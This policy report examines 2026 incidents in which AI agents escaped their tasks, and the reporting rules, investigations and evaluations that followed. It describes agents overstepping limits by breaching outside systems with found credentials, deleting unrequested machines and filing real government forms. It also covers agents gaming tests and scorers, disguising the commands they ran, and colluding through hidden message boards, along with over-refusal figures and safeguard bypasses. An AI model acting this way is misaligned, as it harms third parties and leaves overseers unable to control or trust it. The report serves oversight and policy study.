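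Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 products in the index have a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, or another programme for reporting them. These programmes are a useful start, but companies usually design them for security flaws. Their rules may not cover mistakes such as an agent booking a non-refundable flight too early, even though this would matter more to a traveller than most software bugs.

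Agents create a further difficulty because testing them can harm third parties, and the developer can give up only its own right to sue. Suppose a researcher tests whether the Lisbon assistant releases the rooms it puts on hold. If the test uses real guesthouses and the assistant fails, an owner loses bookings, and neither the developer nor the travel agency can consent to that loss for the owner. Legal protection should therefore depend on researchers using their own accounts and test sites, or getting permission from anyone else the agent might affect.

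### When a realistic test harms a stranger

Professional evaluators face the same problem with more dangerous agents, as the accidents at AISI and Irregular showed. Tests in a closed environment are safer but may underestimate an agent that would normally download tools or look up information. Tests on the open internet are more realistic but put people at risk who never agreed to take part.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building finer controls into its simulated networks. It is also adding monitors that can block an agent's actions during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI thinks evaluators should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit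 the possible damage in advance.

These measures still allow fairly realistic tests. An evaluator could let an agent download from a list of approved sites but block it from posting messages or uploading files. For the Lisbon assistant, a copy of a booking site with invented guesthouses would reveal most planning errors without anyone losing a booking. The copy would be less useful for studying whether an agent respects real people's interests, because an agent that recognises a fake site may behave differently on a real one.

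Laws that give more evaluators access to powerful models should therefore also set safety standards for the tests. The Illinois rules on security and confidentiality require auditors to follow the developer's own protocols, which mainly protect the developer. Protecting third parties also requires a monitored test environment, a person with authority to stop the test, and an evaluator who can pay for any damage.

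Evaluators also need outside scrutiny when their own tests go wrong. In August AISI said it intended to have METR independently review its July accident. The two organisations were still discussing what the review would cover, so AISI, like OpenAI, had a say in what its investigators would ask.

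## Does reporting and investigating incidents prevent later ones?

A review like the one AISI planned helps other organisations only if they hear about its findings and change how they run agents. For reporting to prevent a later incident, people have to notice what an agent did, recognise it as serious, report it, find the cause, tell others with the same weakness, and change a practice. Even if each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, only about 53% of incidents would lead to a changed practice (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53).

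Each of these steps failed at least once in 2026. Anthropic did not notice its earliest case at Irregular for about seven months. OpenAI's on-call staff noticed an alert on 27 June and knew its cause, but did not classify it as a reason to stop the agents.

A company that recognises a serious event may still report it late or to the wrong place. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox.

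Companies can also misjudge the cause of an incident, as OpenAI did in its first account of the Hugging Face attack. A developer that relied on that account might have restricted access to its test solutions but done nothing about the automatic scorer, which the agents were mainly trying to learn about.

Other organisations may learn of an incident too late to prevent a similar one. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and according to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public only nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. During that time, other developers could not check whether their own tests had the same fault.

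Finally, a company may apply a lesson too narrowly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. By August, Anthropic had already published its first account of agents reaching real systems, but that account concerned hacking tests, and the company had not yet fixed the same problem in form-filling.

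### What companies have to report

Laws can compel a company to report, but the current ones set a threshold that most of the 2026 incidents did not reach.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", mainly one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police if danger is imminent | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Covered if the incident is serious enough |
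| New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not covered | Disputed |

Fischer and Presta find that no agent's escape so far has clearly met the threshold in the American state laws. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. California's rule on deception comes closest to applying, because it requires no injury. It applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception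 shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to. The Commission has advised that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is stricter and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. But GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

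A short deadline also doesn't speed up detection, because it usually runs from discovery. Anthropic's false police tip dates from 18 July, but Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour rule would have shortened that delay of more than two months by a few days at most. Such a rule could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they only have to report the ones they find. Reporting duties therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor agents.

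### The Super Intelligence Force's instruction

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. But in October, after Anthropic's disclosures that month, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the instruction a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

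A court probably could not enforce the accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September. Trump has called it "morally binding", which is different from legally binding. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes the task force as a group of advisers. According to the White House, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The government can still put pressure on a company that ignores the accord, for example by buying from a competitor or using existing powers to demand documents, as the FTC did in October.

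The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. In November, he described progress on national standards for developers' reports, according to Reuters. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI.

Federal agencies have published a much better definition of an incident than the state laws contain. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. It can occur during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if no outsider is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that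 created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

The guide treats an agent that follows an attacker's hidden commands as instructed, so hijacking is primarily a different problem from an agent exceeding its task on its own. The distinction helps in finding causes, because protecting an agent from attackers does not prevent the second problem, but it matters less to a victim, who suffers the same loss either way.

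Under this definition, OpenAI would arguably have had something to report by 26 May, when agents in training had reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An early report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff did not foresee what the behaviour would lead to. But another developer that had seen its own agents pass messages might have recognised the pattern.

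The guide also asks organisations to agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, rehearse their response and give outsiders a way to report an agent's behaviour. An agreed scoring method could have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June, when they had to judge the alert's importance while the agents were still working.

### Should companies that report get legal relief?

Hoefer points out that an honest incident report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Other developers need those facts to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove that the company was careless.

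Reuters reports that in November the task force discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force urged agencies to grant at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

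Under a later memo, dated 7 December, agencies are to spend a year encouraging voluntary reports and are expected to propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

The relief seems designed mainly for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, so it fits Hugging Face better than OpenAI. This makes it easier to reconcile with the administration's earlier position, which *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes as an embrace of legal liability to enforce AI safety. The government can protect an attacked company from its regulator and still let people sue the developer of the agent that attacked it. It is less clear what would happen to a developer that reported its own agent. GovAI recommends trying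 "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage developers to report early and candidly.

An invented example shows how much relief a developer might need. Suppose it would face a $1 million penalty for the carelessness that led to an incident, and outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out. Staying silent has an expected cost of $200,000, while reporting costs the full $1 million. Relief must cut the penalty by more than 80% to make reporting cheaper. If agent identifiers and better logs raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a cut of just over 40% would be enough. The law could also add a penalty for concealment. With a 20% chance of discovery, an additional penalty of more than $4 million would make reporting cheaper without any relief.

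The objection to relief is that companies that expect forgiveness have less reason to prevent incidents. This is a serious objection to waiving compensation, which can be large and which victims need, but a weaker one to waiving a regulator's fines, at least in California, where they are too small to deter a large developer. A reasonable compromise would leave victims' claims intact and waive fines for prompt and complete reports, except when a company concealed an incident or kept reporting the same failure without fixing it.

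### What confidential reporting did for aviation

Since the 1970s, American aviation has offered leniency in exchange for information about incidents. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots received no warning.

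The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing reports. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection excludes crimes and accidents.

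The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the regulator. It can compel companies to provide evidence, and it publishes its findings. Nobody may use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can still sue and present the underlying facts. The board cannot write rules, but the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days.

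NASA has received about two million confidential reports. From 1998 to 2008, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83%, according to a joint government and industry programme that used accident and incident data to choose safety improvements. This is good evidence that an industry can learn from shared information, but it doesn't show how much confidential reporting contributed, because airlines also gained newer aircraft and better warning equipment and training in those years.

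*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to consider design choices, including whether a regulator or another agency should run the system. Aviation's experience supports using another agency for voluntary reports, since pilots came to trust NASA partly because it had no power to punish them.

The comparison with AI has limits. Pilots report their own mistakes and share the danger with their passengers, whereas an AI company reports on its own business and most of the harm may be to people outside the company. A closer equivalent would be a confidential channel for the company's engineers, including those who knew about OpenAI's message board in May. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a description of an incident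 might reveal which company it was. Models are also replaced faster, sometimes within months, while an aircraft type may fly for decades. A finding about one model's behaviour can therefore be out of date before the investigation ends, though lessons about test environments and monitoring should last longer.

### Finding the root cause

Investigators can often trace a plane crash to a broken part, but there may be no such part to find when an agent goes beyond its task. A company can close the route the agent used without learning why the agent was looking for one. OpenAI did this when it repaired its shared service in early July, and the agents soon found another way out.

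METR has proposed root-cause investigations that would establish both what happened in an incident and why, The Decoder reports. To establish what happened, investigators would examine which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents colluded or deceived people. They would also ask whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. To explain why, they would look for training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies addressed the cause.

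Investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to use AI tools to search the training data for similar incidents. A more thorough investigation could use ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of the training data and see whether it behaves differently.

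METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower initial ones that could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* alone documented 44 incidents, and fully investigating every incident would be impractical even for a well-funded developer. METR therefore proposes reserving full investigations for the most serious incidents.

The terms of the investigation at OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the remedies were adequate, the two questions most relevant to preventing a repeat. Both would have been difficult to answer anyway. Reproducing the attack means running a dangerous model again, this time in an environment that contains it. Ablation tests may require expensive retraining, and a cheaper test on a smaller model might not give the same result.

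Evidence can also disappear before investigators arrive, as the agents' first message board did when OpenAI rebuilt its shared service. GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also have authorities check that developers make the changes they promise, because an accurate account of the cause is of little use if the developer can ignore it.

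### What OpenAI changed, and whether other laboratories learned

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some training, improved its monitors and adopted its 30-minute rule, which makes a halt the default after the most severe alerts. If that rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to stop the agents, because staff had already traced the alert to real activity. The halt would have come two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

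This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert among the most severe and used the pause well. In early July, OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations after two days without understanding what the agents had been doing. The federal guide is right to ask organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they restart, and for OpenAI such a requirement may matter as much as the rule on when to stop.

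The Australian case suggests that OpenAI was slower to improve how it informed others. The company apologised for its handling of the breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Australia's government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. One is that officials consider deadlines for reporting agents' misbehaviour, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting rule.

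A late disclosure can be a sign of learning. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old records, which is the clearest evidence from 2026 that one company's report can improve detection at another. Other late disclosures are less encouraging. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Those companies had either not looked hard enough or not told anyone what they found.

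Incidents that began after the July disclosures are stronger evidence that organizations had not learned from earlier incidents elsewhere. AISI's agents started acting against outsiders only four days after OpenAI's announcement, which left little time to redesign an evaluation. Anthropic had more time before the August visa applications, and could also learn from its own incidents.

The number of disclosures cannot show whether agents are becoming safer. NASA receives far more reports a month than it did in the 1970s because more people now report what they see, even though flying has become much safer. For a meaningful comparison of AI agents, each developer would need to disclose how many runs it searched, how it searched them and how many incidents it found. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for its search of past runs. Unless all the major developers do so regularly and count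 incidents in the same way, outsiders cannot tell whether a rise in reports means more misbehaviour or better detection.

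## Can governance act before an incident reveals what agents can do?

Reports and investigations begin with something an agent has already done. To prevent the first serious incident of a given kind, a government has to rely on predictions, which may be wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee which of its effects will need correcting. Once the harm is obvious, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

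The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of general-purpose AI with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but researchers need time to collect evidence about the effects. A government that acts too early may entrench a rule that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

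The review shows how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. It appeared in February 2026 and covered work published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. That arguably still held in July, since OpenAI did regain control of its agents. But few readers in February would have expected hundreds of agents to break into a company together by then.

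Companies that run agents have some of the evidence of what agents can do before any harm occurs. It therefore matters who knew what, as well as what anyone could have predicted.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are conditional commitments, in which the developer decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Supporters like them because nobody has to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and because they place little burden on a developer whose models never reach the threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

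The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears from those that require a developer to provide evidence of safety before release. The choice determines who bears the consequences when a model has been poorly tested, because the first kind lets its release go ahead while the second delays it until the developer provides that evidence.

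Conditional commitments are only as reliable as the tests that trigger them, and the company usually runs those tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing could miss a dangerous ability before release. Defenders of these commitments can reply that a developer may respond to uncertainty as if the test had found the ability. Several developers did so in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards without waiting for an attack.

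This is good evidence that companies will act on an uncertain warning when they can still release the product. A promise to stop is harder to keep, and Anthropic has retreated from its earlier commitments to pause development. OpenAI has moved in the other direction since July. It is setting thresholds for intervening in a training run based on how badly a model misbehaves, regardless of how capable the model is, and extending its evaluations to models it uses only internally. Both changes address real gaps, though OpenAI still sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

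### Rules that produce evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986 contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

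Casper and colleagues also point out that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had business ties to the industry. That is a reason to examine the article's argument closely, but it does not refute the argument.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on deploying certain models is a substantive rule, while a duty to register a model or document its risks is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt documentation duties sooner, because those duties would supply the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection, incident reports and registration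 of frontier models whether or not the developer deploys them.

Registration would have suited OpenAI's research model better than rules that take effect when a model is released. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a duty to register based on computing power would probably have covered both. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but a mistake would mean unnecessary paperwork for some companies. A process rule is also easy to repeal, so it does well by Collingridge's standard.

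One objection is that 15 measures would overburden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Another objection is that documentation would lead to stricter regulation or more lawsuits. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people to act, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. The second reply is stronger, since a voluntary promise may burden a company less than a legal duty to do the same thing.

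The events of 2026 raise the harder objection that a company can hold the evidence and still not act. Casper and colleagues partly anticipated this. They want courts to be able to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a company that recorded a danger and ignored it would be at a disadvantage. In February 2025 they found no such rule in any of the seven jurisdictions they examined. Without a duty to keep records, a careful engineer who documents a danger can create more legal risk for the company than one who doesn't. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing dangers down, because a plaintiff might find the document.

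American states have since adopted several of the 15 measures, including incident reports in California and independent audits in Illinois.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They want society to prepare for harm from many sources instead of trying to stop a dangerous technology at one point. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent AI would make things much worse.

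Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, restated the case two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also warns governments to invest heavily in resilience now or be forced later into extraordinary measures, such as trying to stop the spread of AI, that are more burdensome and less effective. Efforts to stop the spread are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. Stephen Downes, who summarised the essay, picks out three more of its complaints about extraordinary measures: they restrict people because of anticipated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government.

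Downes also reports what the essay treats as the major objection to resilience, which is that it requires action and investment from far more people than restriction does. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an advantage, because defences spread across society do not all fail at once.

The incidents of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. Hugging Face's monitoring and an alert open-source maintainer limited the damage without a forecast of what agents could do. But two of the companies that Anthropic's agents entered had noticed nothing, and Hugging Face had lost data before it shut the intruder out. Relying on resilience also raises a question of fairness, because Hugging Face has to pay for protection against OpenAI's tests. A large firm may accept that cost, but the guesthouse owner in the Lisbon example cannot hire a security team.

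Casper and colleagues criticise Narayanan and Kapoor for dismissing estimates of the probability of extreme AI risk as meaningless. Their positions are closer than this criticism suggests, since Narayanan and Kapoor call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal and process rules would help achieve it. They still disagree about restricting activity before anyone has demonstrated harm. The events of July settled much of that disagreement for poorly contained tests of hacking agents, because such tests have now caused harm.

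### What people knew before the break-in

Several warnings preceded the intrusion at Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They differed in how specific they were and in who received them.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who knew | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | OpenAI's agents left each other notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI | The messages continued into June |
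| May | METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments | The public, and four companies in more detail | The companies and governments | METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026 |
| Before 9 July | Evaluators saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat in tests, and AISI had a security alert | AISI, METR and OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed the findings and made the model broadly available |
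| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents' activity in the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff | The same staff | They advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Agents had gained administrator rights over a shared service | OpenAI's incident leaders, who did not know about the message board | The same leaders | They fixed known flaws, and cyber tests resumed |
| 9 July | OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 | The public | OpenAI and its customers | OpenAI advised users to supervise long coding tasks |

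METR warned publicly that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months", but it did not predict an attack on any particular company. A regulator could reasonably have used the 44 incidents in METR's report to require monitoring of internal agents, but not to halt a particular test at OpenAI.

Only OpenAI had specific warnings, and one of them involved the eventual victim. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May other agents used exposed user credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion. There is a record of the internal team seeing the messages and the internet access, but not of it seeing the use of credentials, so it may have missed the most revealing activity.

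OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair qualification for the first notes in May, which might have looked like a curiosity. It is less convincing for 27 June, when staff knew what had caused the alert. This list also leaves out the alerts that proved harmless, so to judge how obvious the danger was, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had received and safely dismissed.

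### What the GPT-5.6 system card got right

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, one day after agents regained access to the internet and two days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber ability, below its top level, "Critical".

OpenAI defines these levels in almost the same terms as tiers 2 and 3 of its governance framework. Critical means, in short, that a model can attack well-protected systems without human guidance.

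To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI had the model spend several days at a time looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. It found credible leads but never produced a complete working attack. Irregular also found limits against well-protected targets. AISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if it already had access and someone directed it to.

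In its August report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". That comes close to the definition of Critical, but it doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since an unreleased model did most of the damage, many agents worked together, and the July tests had rated GPT-5.6 models one at a time. However, the card covered only the models that OpenAI was releasing, so even a careful reader on 9 July would have learned nothing from it about the more dangerous model.

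The card's section on behaviour was a better guide. OpenAI took the beginnings of real work sessions by its own staff, let the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue them in a simulated environment, and had a monitor grade the model's actions. The model rarely took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. In one session from internal use, a user had allowed it to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, it copied login credentials between machines without permission so that a job could keep running.

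AISI saw attempts to cheat in 12% of its cyber tests of the model, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service using credentials it had found would work there, which set off AISI's security alert. AISI described the credentials as non-sensitive, but the July break-in also centered on an impossible task, an outside service and the use of credentials.

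OpenAI published a relevant warning two days before the intrusion. The warning changed little, partly because the High and Critical ratings describe what a model can do, and a model's rating does not rise when it becomes more willing to exceed its instructions. Such a change does not trigger a commitment tied only to capability thresholds.

### Why tests can miss an ability

OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound because better instructions, further training, longer runs or different software might bring out more ability than the testers saw. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability, which includes giving it enough time. For the card, OpenAI stopped attempts at ExploitGym tasks after two or six hours. Its later investigation found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had longer to work on a task.

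A test with few attempts can also miss a dangerous capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten attempts to complete AISI's second simulated network, which had stronger defences, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one series out of 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Testers who want to rule out a rare but dangerous success need hundreds of attempts, and long tests are expensive.

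A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider its measurement of the model's time horizon robust. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI rightly warns that the lower figure could mean that the model notices tests less often or that it mentions them less often.

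A model can recognise that it is being tested and still misunderstand the test's purpose. In one of Apollo's assessments, the model was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Apollo also gave the model a reason to answer questions incorrectly, and the model's accuracy did not drop. This is some evidence against deliberate underperformance, at least in simple question-and-answer tests.

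Replaying real work sessions reduces the problem, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI saw very little reasoning about graders or rewards in its replays. When it asked a model to tell a coding replay from the original session, the model picked the replay 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But replays depend on past work, so they are less informative about new kinds of tasks.

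Few tests measure what separate agents can do together. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. Ten separate test runs would all miss it 99% of the time. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70). If that agent can tell the others, all 1,200 can use the flaw. The group's ability then depends on its best member and on how well the agents communicate, which tests of isolated agents don't measure.

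### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, at first misunderstood the incident even though OpenAI had already disclosed it. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started several helpers, and thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other were probably garbled. The scale of the cooperation surprised Cotra, as did the finding that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn about the scorer.

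Cotra was also struck by how far agents would go to help each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group, and several ended their runs early as a result. Others improved the group's tools even though this did not help with their own tasks. A test that gives a single agent a single goal cannot reveal this behaviour, because it includes no other agents to help.

The last surprise was that in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command while it ran another. Most of these cases seemed to be small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, but they also affected what human investigators read. Cotra's account differs, at least in emphasis, from OpenAI's assurance that its own logs stayed intact, and it is more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on transcripts.

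Cotra concludes that agents at the leading companies will probably be able to establish a lasting, hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months of late August, and that a later incident may give a less visible warning. This is a personal forecast based on one investigator's sense of how fast agents are changing, but it is specific enough to check, and METR's next assessment would be a good time to do so. The surprises are firmer evidence. If a specialist who knew about the break-in still underestimated it, regulators had little chance of predicting its form beforehand.

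### Ignorance of an ability and failure to act

In early July, OpenAI did not know that its agents could take over another company's servers, and better tests might have reduced that ignorance. But it did know that agents had gone beyond their permitted environment, and some of its staff knew that the agents were communicating. No capability test would have fixed the failure to act on this known behaviour.

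The failure to act probably mattered more. Agents had repeatedly gone outside their limits and nobody could yet explain why. That was reason enough to stop the run on 27 June and to keep the tests closed on 7 July, even without an estimate of the agents' hacking ability. A default pause, like the one OpenAI has since adopted, also fits Collingridge's standard well because the company can restart the run once it understands what happened.

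Governments, by contrast, had METR's general warning but not the alerts, so their problem was mostly ignorance. A duty to report near misses could have given them the missing facts, but an official might well have accepted the judgement of OpenAI's staff that the June run did not need to stop. Reporting would therefore work better alongside a default pause, so that prevention does not depend on an official overruling the company's experts.

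### Restricting access before any harm

Developers can also limit who uses a model or what it will do for them. GPT-5.6 is broadly available, but OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for users it has vetted. OpenAI argues that broad access helps defenders because the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, though the company says this advantage may narrow as models improve. Its argument is close to the resilience argument, but OpenAI also profits from broad access.

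The benefits of such restrictions are hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks they prevented. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. In a deliberately difficult test, its monitors caught 80.6% of the risky cyber cases. AISI found general ways around the safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, and expects more to emerge after the fixes. The restrictions make attacks slower and easier to notice, but they will not stop a capable, persistent attacker.

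The filters' drawbacks are easier to see. OpenAI acknowledges that they inconvenience legitimate users, and Hugging Face found in July that commercial models would not help it analyse the attack. Results from biology show that a developer can reduce wrongful refusals. In OpenAI's tests of the models without their outer safeguards, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of harmless requests in advanced biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%. But over the same period, the share of unsafe responses to the most dangerous biology requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. A developer can loosen an early restriction as it learns more, but doing so may reduce protection.

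A government can also restrict access to a model. Export controls allow the US Department of Commerce to require a licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or people. Ted Lieu said that the department used these powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If so, this was an unusually clear case of a government acting on what a model could do before it had caused a known disaster.

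Lieu was promoting a bill at the time, and his account includes no date, no terms and no evidence that the restriction prevented an attack, so it only weakly supports claims about how well export controls work. Export controls are probably quick to impose, because the department can use powers it already has. But they probably harm foreign hospitals, banks and software firms that could have used the same models to find flaws in their own systems.

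The restriction also covered only who could use the model, and such limits do not control what a model does for an approved user. Two days after Lieu's statement, agents in AISI's tests began acting against outsiders, and Mythos 5 was responsible for most of those actions. The controls, if they were still in force, had not kept the model from a foreign evaluator, though there are good reasons to give evaluators access. At OpenAI in July, the user was the developer itself.

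## Do these tools reach open-weight agents and agents run from abroad?

User vetting and export licensing work only while a developer controls who gets its model, and a company gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model.

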